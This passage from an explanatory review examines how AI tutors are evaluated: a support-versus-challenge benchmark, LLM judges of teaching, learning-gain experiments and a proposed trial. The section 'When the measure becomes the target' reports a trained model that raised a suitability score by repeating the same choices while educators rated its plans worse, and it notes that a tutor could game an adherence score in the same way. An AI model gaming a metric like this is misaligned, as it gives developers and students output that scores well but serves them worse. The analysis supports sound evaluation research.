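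In one of these moments, a student starting a new problem said they didn't need help, but the tutor still led them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher judged that this took away the student's chance to make sense of the problem alone. A Socratic prompt could have produced exactly those questions. Unlike the beginner with the bus fares, who needed more help than the stance allowed, this student needed less than the tutor gave.

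The benchmark replays 520 such moments, half of which call for support and half for challenge. Challenge can mean asking for an explanation, setting a harder problem or leaving the student to work alone. The model being tested reads the lesson up to that point and takes over as tutor for three turns, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the student. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then decides whether the tutor made the kind of move the teachers wanted without helping too much. Each model was tested with both a plain prompt, with instructions to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and a detailed one, with guidance on when to support and when to challenge.

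| Tutor | Suitable support, plain prompt | Suitable support, detailed prompt | Suitable challenge, plain prompt | Suitable challenge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 86% | 21% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 90% | 22% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 77% | 5% | 53% |

With the plain prompt, the models mostly helped too much. The human tutors in the original lessons scored 46% for support and 18% for challenge, but these scores aren't representative of human tutoring, because the teachers had instructions to pick moments that had gone badly.

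The detailed prompt clearly changed what the models did, but it may not have made all of them better at adapting to the situation. A tutor can support and challenge in the same replay, so one that always did both could score well on both measures. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.18 with either prompt, the same as the human tutors. Its challenge score quadrupled with the detailed prompt, but it seems to have asked for more explanations in both kinds of moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from about 0.14 to more than 0.3, which is better evidence that it adapted.

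What suits a moment is also partly a matter of opinion. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed 68% of the time, and for challenge, 63%. The judge found only 55% of the challenge cases that teachers had described. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't yet examined whether tutors that do well on their benchmark improve real students' learning.

### When the measure becomes the target

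Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, trained a tutor to raise a score for how well its teaching suited the learner, and educators thought the result was worse.

In their measure, the model reads a short description of a learner and plans five learning activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. A table based on theories of learning scores each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suits that learner, and the plan's score is the average of all 25. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on the highest-scoring choices. They then took the 30 learners for whom Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's original plans had scored lowest and compared those plans with the trained model's.

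The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the original plans 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. Before any training, Qwen3-32B scored almost the same as Gemini on these cases, so switching models doesn't explain the higher score.

The problem was that the measure scores each activity separately and averages the results, as if the learner were the same in the fifth activity as in the first. In an invented example where the only choice is how much support to give a novice, close guidance scores 0.8, lighter support 0.4 and independent work 0.

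| Plan | Activity 1 | Activity 2 | Activity 3 | Activity 4 | Activity 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support fades | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Support never changes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

A good teacher withdraws support as the novice improves, but the measure rewards a plan that never does. Even with a carefully filled-in table of scores, the highest-scoring plan would be the best single activity repeated five times. The trained model learned to do this, repeating its choices throughout every plan, including those for 200 learners it had not seen in training. For one of the five choices, the type of mental task, it also gave all 200 learners the same type, repeated practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall average still rose.

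Many educators noticed the repetition, and those who complained of it gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who didn't. However, the new plans also came with stock descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner, which probably accounts for some of the drop. When the imagined learner could progress from one activity to the next, the new plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. The study shows that a measure conflicted with educators' opinions, but it doesn't show a loss of learning, because no students used the plans.

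An adherence score that averages separate turns has the same weakness. A tutor trained to maximize it could ask "What have you tried so far?" in every turn and never leak anything. The risk is small when developers use the score only to evaluate a tutor and not to train it. Developers who do train on it should first work out what behavior would earn a perfect score, then check the trained tutor with measures not used in training, such as how often it repeats itself.

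### From expert ratings to learning gains

Educators' opinions also don't settle whether keeping the stance helps students learn. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons on qualities such as how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. They compared the models' ratings with those of trained observers and with the teachers' value-added scores for the year, which are based on students' test results.

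The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the observers. Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' were no better, and often worse, at identifying the classes that learned more. Combining models frequently made the match with learning gains even worse, whether by giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge or by counting only unanimous verdicts. The choice of model explained 4.8% of the variation in the errors, and the choice among three prompts explained 1.0%, so a different model or a reworded prompt would probably not have helped much.

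The observers' own ratings were only weakly related to learning. Hardy and Kim measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of lessons, 0 if they agree no more than chance and −1 if they always disagree. For four of the qualities, tau between the observers' ratings and the learning gains was between 0.02 and 0.12. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.12 means the better-rated lesson belonged to the class with larger gains in 56% of pairs. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because observers can't tell much about a whole year from a few minutes of one lesson.

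The study used simple prompts and tested language models as judges of human teachers, not as tutors. It asked them to rate the teaching, not to identify particular moves, so it doesn't rule out using AI judges to check whether a tutor keeps its teaching stance. But agreement among several AI judges that a tutor teaches well isn't evidence that its students learn.

### How often studies measure learning

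Few studies of AI tutors test whether students learn. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning gains in real students, and only one of these tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new kinds of problem. Of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, 10 measured learning. Many of the others had different aims, such as building a simulated student, so a study that didn't measure learning did not necessarily fall short. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that the benefit depends on how the help is structured, whether students engage with it and when researchers test them.

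The experiment by Asher and colleagues, published after that review's cut-off date, is one of the better tests of a Socratic tutor. They recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for a fence around a field and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, participants received either the correct answer, the answer with a general explanation, the answer with both a general explanation and an explanation of their own error, or a chat with a Socratic tutor running on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

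On harder versions of the practice problems, the Socratic group scored 54%, compared with 48% and 42% for the two groups that read explanations. The advantage over those two groups combined was 0.24 standard deviations and only just significant (*p* = 0.048). The Socratic group had no significant advantage on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. The researchers had predicted that the tutor wouldn't help and that participants would find it a burden, but the Socratic group reported less frustration than the groups that read explanations. The reduction in perceived burden was greatest among participants who knew least at the start. Socratic questioning therefore doesn't have to frustrate beginners, at least when the tutor gives the answer after six unsuccessful replies.

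The Socratic group also practised for 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others. Extra practice problems might have helped the other groups just as much. The test came straight after the session, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would have lasted a month.

### Why adherence matters even if it doesn't predict learning

Asher and colleagues didn't report coding their chats for whether the tutor was Socratic. In the one chat printed in the paper, the participant has to allow for a 10-foot gate in a fence, and the tutor eventually asks how to write the length of that side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening". That question contains most of the answer. If the other chats are similar, the experiment may have shown the benefit of strong hints rather than Socratic questioning, and a school that bought a stricter Socratic tutor might not see the same gain. The chats are public,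 so someone could code them to check.

This difficulty is greater in trials that pool different tutors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers Socratic coaches in 19 classes, but also study tutors and assistants that answered questions about the syllabus. An average over all of these can't show what the Socratic coaching contributed.

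Poor adherence can also hide a real effect. Suppose a tutor that only problematizes would raise test scores by 0.4 standard deviations over one that only structures, and that the effect is proportional to the difference in teaching. An experiment comparing these tutors would need about 98 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the actual tutors differ by only 40 percentage points in how often they problematize, the effect shrinks to 0.16 standard deviations and the experiment would need about 613 students per group. With only 98, researchers would most likely miss the effect and might conclude that the teaching style makes no difference. The pharmacist study avoids this ambiguity because the researchers coded the replies.

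### A study that would connect the two

To link a stance to learning, researchers would have to measure adherence, suitability and learning in the same sessions. They could assign students at random to four tutors that use the same model and cover the same problems:

1. a tutor told to ask guiding questions, with a written rule for when to help directly
2. the same tutor, with a second model that checks each reply against the prompt and has it rewritten if necessary
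3. a tutor told to explain directly
4. a tutor with no prescribed stance

All students would get the same amount of study time over several weeks, with extra practice problems for those who finish early. The tutor should step in after each mistake instead of waiting for students to ask, because a stance can't affect students who never see it. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo in which students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes.

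Coders who don't know the test results would label each turn for adherence to the teaching stance. Teachers who haven't seen the prompts would judge whether the student needed help or challenge at a sample of moments. Students would take one test right after the last session and another at least a month later, both without AI and both including unfamiliar problems.

The main analysis should compare the groups as assigned, including sessions in which the tutor slipped. Comparing students whose tutor kept its stance with those whose tutor slipped could mislead, because students who demand the answer can cause the tutor to slip and may also learn less for other reasons. Asher and colleagues' data illustrate the problem. Within the Socratic group, each mistake that a participant corrected with the tutor's help was associated with a test score 0.41 standard deviations higher. The corrections may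 have caused the learning, or the participants who could follow the hints may have been quicker learners anyway.

The second tutor is meant to avoid this problem. It has the same stance as the first but should keep to it better, and students are assigned to it at random. If its students learn more, better adherence is the likely reason, although the rewriting could also improve replies in other ways.

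Each group would need about 272 students at the delayed test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.24 in the fence experiment. If a fifth of students drop out, each group would need to start with 340, or 1,360 across the four groups. The difference between the first two tutors may well be smaller than 0.24, so a pilot should first check that the second model improves adherence enough to be worth testing.
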